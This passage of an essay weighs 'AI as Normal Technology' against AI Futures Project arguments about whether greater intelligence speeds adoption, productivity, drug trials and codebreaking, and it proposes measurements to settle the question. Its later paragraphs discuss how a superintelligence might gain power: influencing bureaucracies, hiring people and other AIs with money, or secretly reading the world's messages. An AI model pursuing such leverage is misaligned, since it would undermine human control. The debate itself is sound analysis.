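*AI as Normal Technology* cites a survey showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. This implied a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that AI makes an assisted hour about 25% more productive (0.035 × 0.25 = 0.00875). At the upper end of that range, a model that doubled the benefit to 50% would add another 0.875 points. Using the existing model for ten times as many hours would raise the total gain to 8.75 points.

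AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that cautious institutions are a poor guide to how quickly people adopt AI. Hospitals take years to approve a prediction tool, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without involving the hospital. The group, which published the AI 2027 scenario of a rapid takeoff, expects the boldest users to set the pace of adoption. Their use of AI has not yet produced a clear rise in national productivity, but GDP leaves out many benefits. A patient may live longer because a doctor catches an error, even if sales don't rise, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to measured output.

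### Where thought is scarce

These results differ largely because the work contains different amounts of thinking. The table extends the earlier example of a research project that was half thinking and half waiting, and shows how much faster a project goes if AI speeds up only the thinking:

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times |
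| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |

Going from ten to a hundred times the speed makes the first project more than five times faster, but the last one only about 1% faster. Cryptanalysis belongs near the top of the table because it needs only mathematics and a computer, while growing cells belongs near the bottom. Returns to intelligence would look steep to someone who studied only codebreaking and flat to someone who studied only laboratory work.

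Easy checking also matters, as it did in chess and mathematics. A computer can test whether an attack on a code works, so a model can make thousands of bad attempts. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced. Self-driving cars also lacked an easy check. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these cars improved through much the same feedback loop as AlphaZero, but over two decades, because developers could not safely put cars that drove badly on millions of roads.

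Change also takes longer when more people have to cooperate. One researcher could find the flaw in HAWK, and its designers could withdraw it in a day because nobody depended on it. Replacing a code that banks, phones and governments already use takes years, even after everyone agrees it is weak.

### Ways around the limits

All four results come from models that still struggle with open-ended work, and a far more capable system might remove obstacles that stop them. Amodei's best example is the clinical trial. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. If half the patients with some disease die within two years, then by the formula from the biology trial, showing that a drug reduces this to 45% takes about 1,600 patients in each group, while showing that a better drug reduces it to 25% takes about 60. Better drug design would therefore shorten the trial without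 any change in the law. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months, partly because the vaccines were so effective.

The shortcut has limits. However well a drug works, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. They also can't learn in six months what the drug does after ten years. An AI with an accurate simulation of the body might avoid the wait, but somebody has to collect the data for the simulation and check it against real patients. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether computer simulation and better regulation could speed up drug testing, so both sides favor trying.

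AI Futures Project argues more generally that a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need fewer experiments of every kind. Today's models need far more examples than people do, but a teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours, so learning to drive doesn't inherently require two decades of road testing. This is a strong reply where a better learner could manage with less data, but not in particle physics, where researchers lack measurements that no existing machine can make.

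The group also expects AI companies to use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape. This depends on whether AI can become much more persuasive than people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't meaningfully outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, while AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. A president commands an army because people accept the office as legitimate, and even a clever argument can't give a machine that legitimacy overnight. But a machine may not need its own authority. As oliviahelens observes, powerful people hire physicists. An AI with money could hire people and other AIs.

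*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that great superiority in one or two areas may be enough for a decisive advantage. Codebreaking is a plausible example, since anyone who could secretly read the world's messages would know what every rival was planning. The results so far don't come close to that, because HAWK was not in use and the full version of AES was not broken.

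The reply as a whole is hard to test early because a limit on AI's benefits looks the same at first as a delay in them. If AI finds an excellent drug in 2026 and testing takes eight years, the benefit won't appear in health statistics until 2034, whichever side is right. Measuring how long each stage takes would provide better evidence sooner. If AI produces ten times as many promising drugs but trials remain as long and fail as often, the obstacles are still limiting progress. If trials get smaller and more of them succeed, intelligence is helping to overcome those obstacles.

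Researchers could run similar tests in the other areas. They could repeat the biology trial every year with the latest models, the same tasks and several hundred people in each group, and see whether the benefit grows as the models improve. In software, they could track the share of reported flaws that maintainers fix within, say, ninety days, which should rise if AI can write repairs that people trust. In the economy, Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that productivity will follow the number of hours people spend using AI. If productivity instead jumps soon after each better model comes out, while hours of use barely change, then a shortage of intelligence was limiting it.
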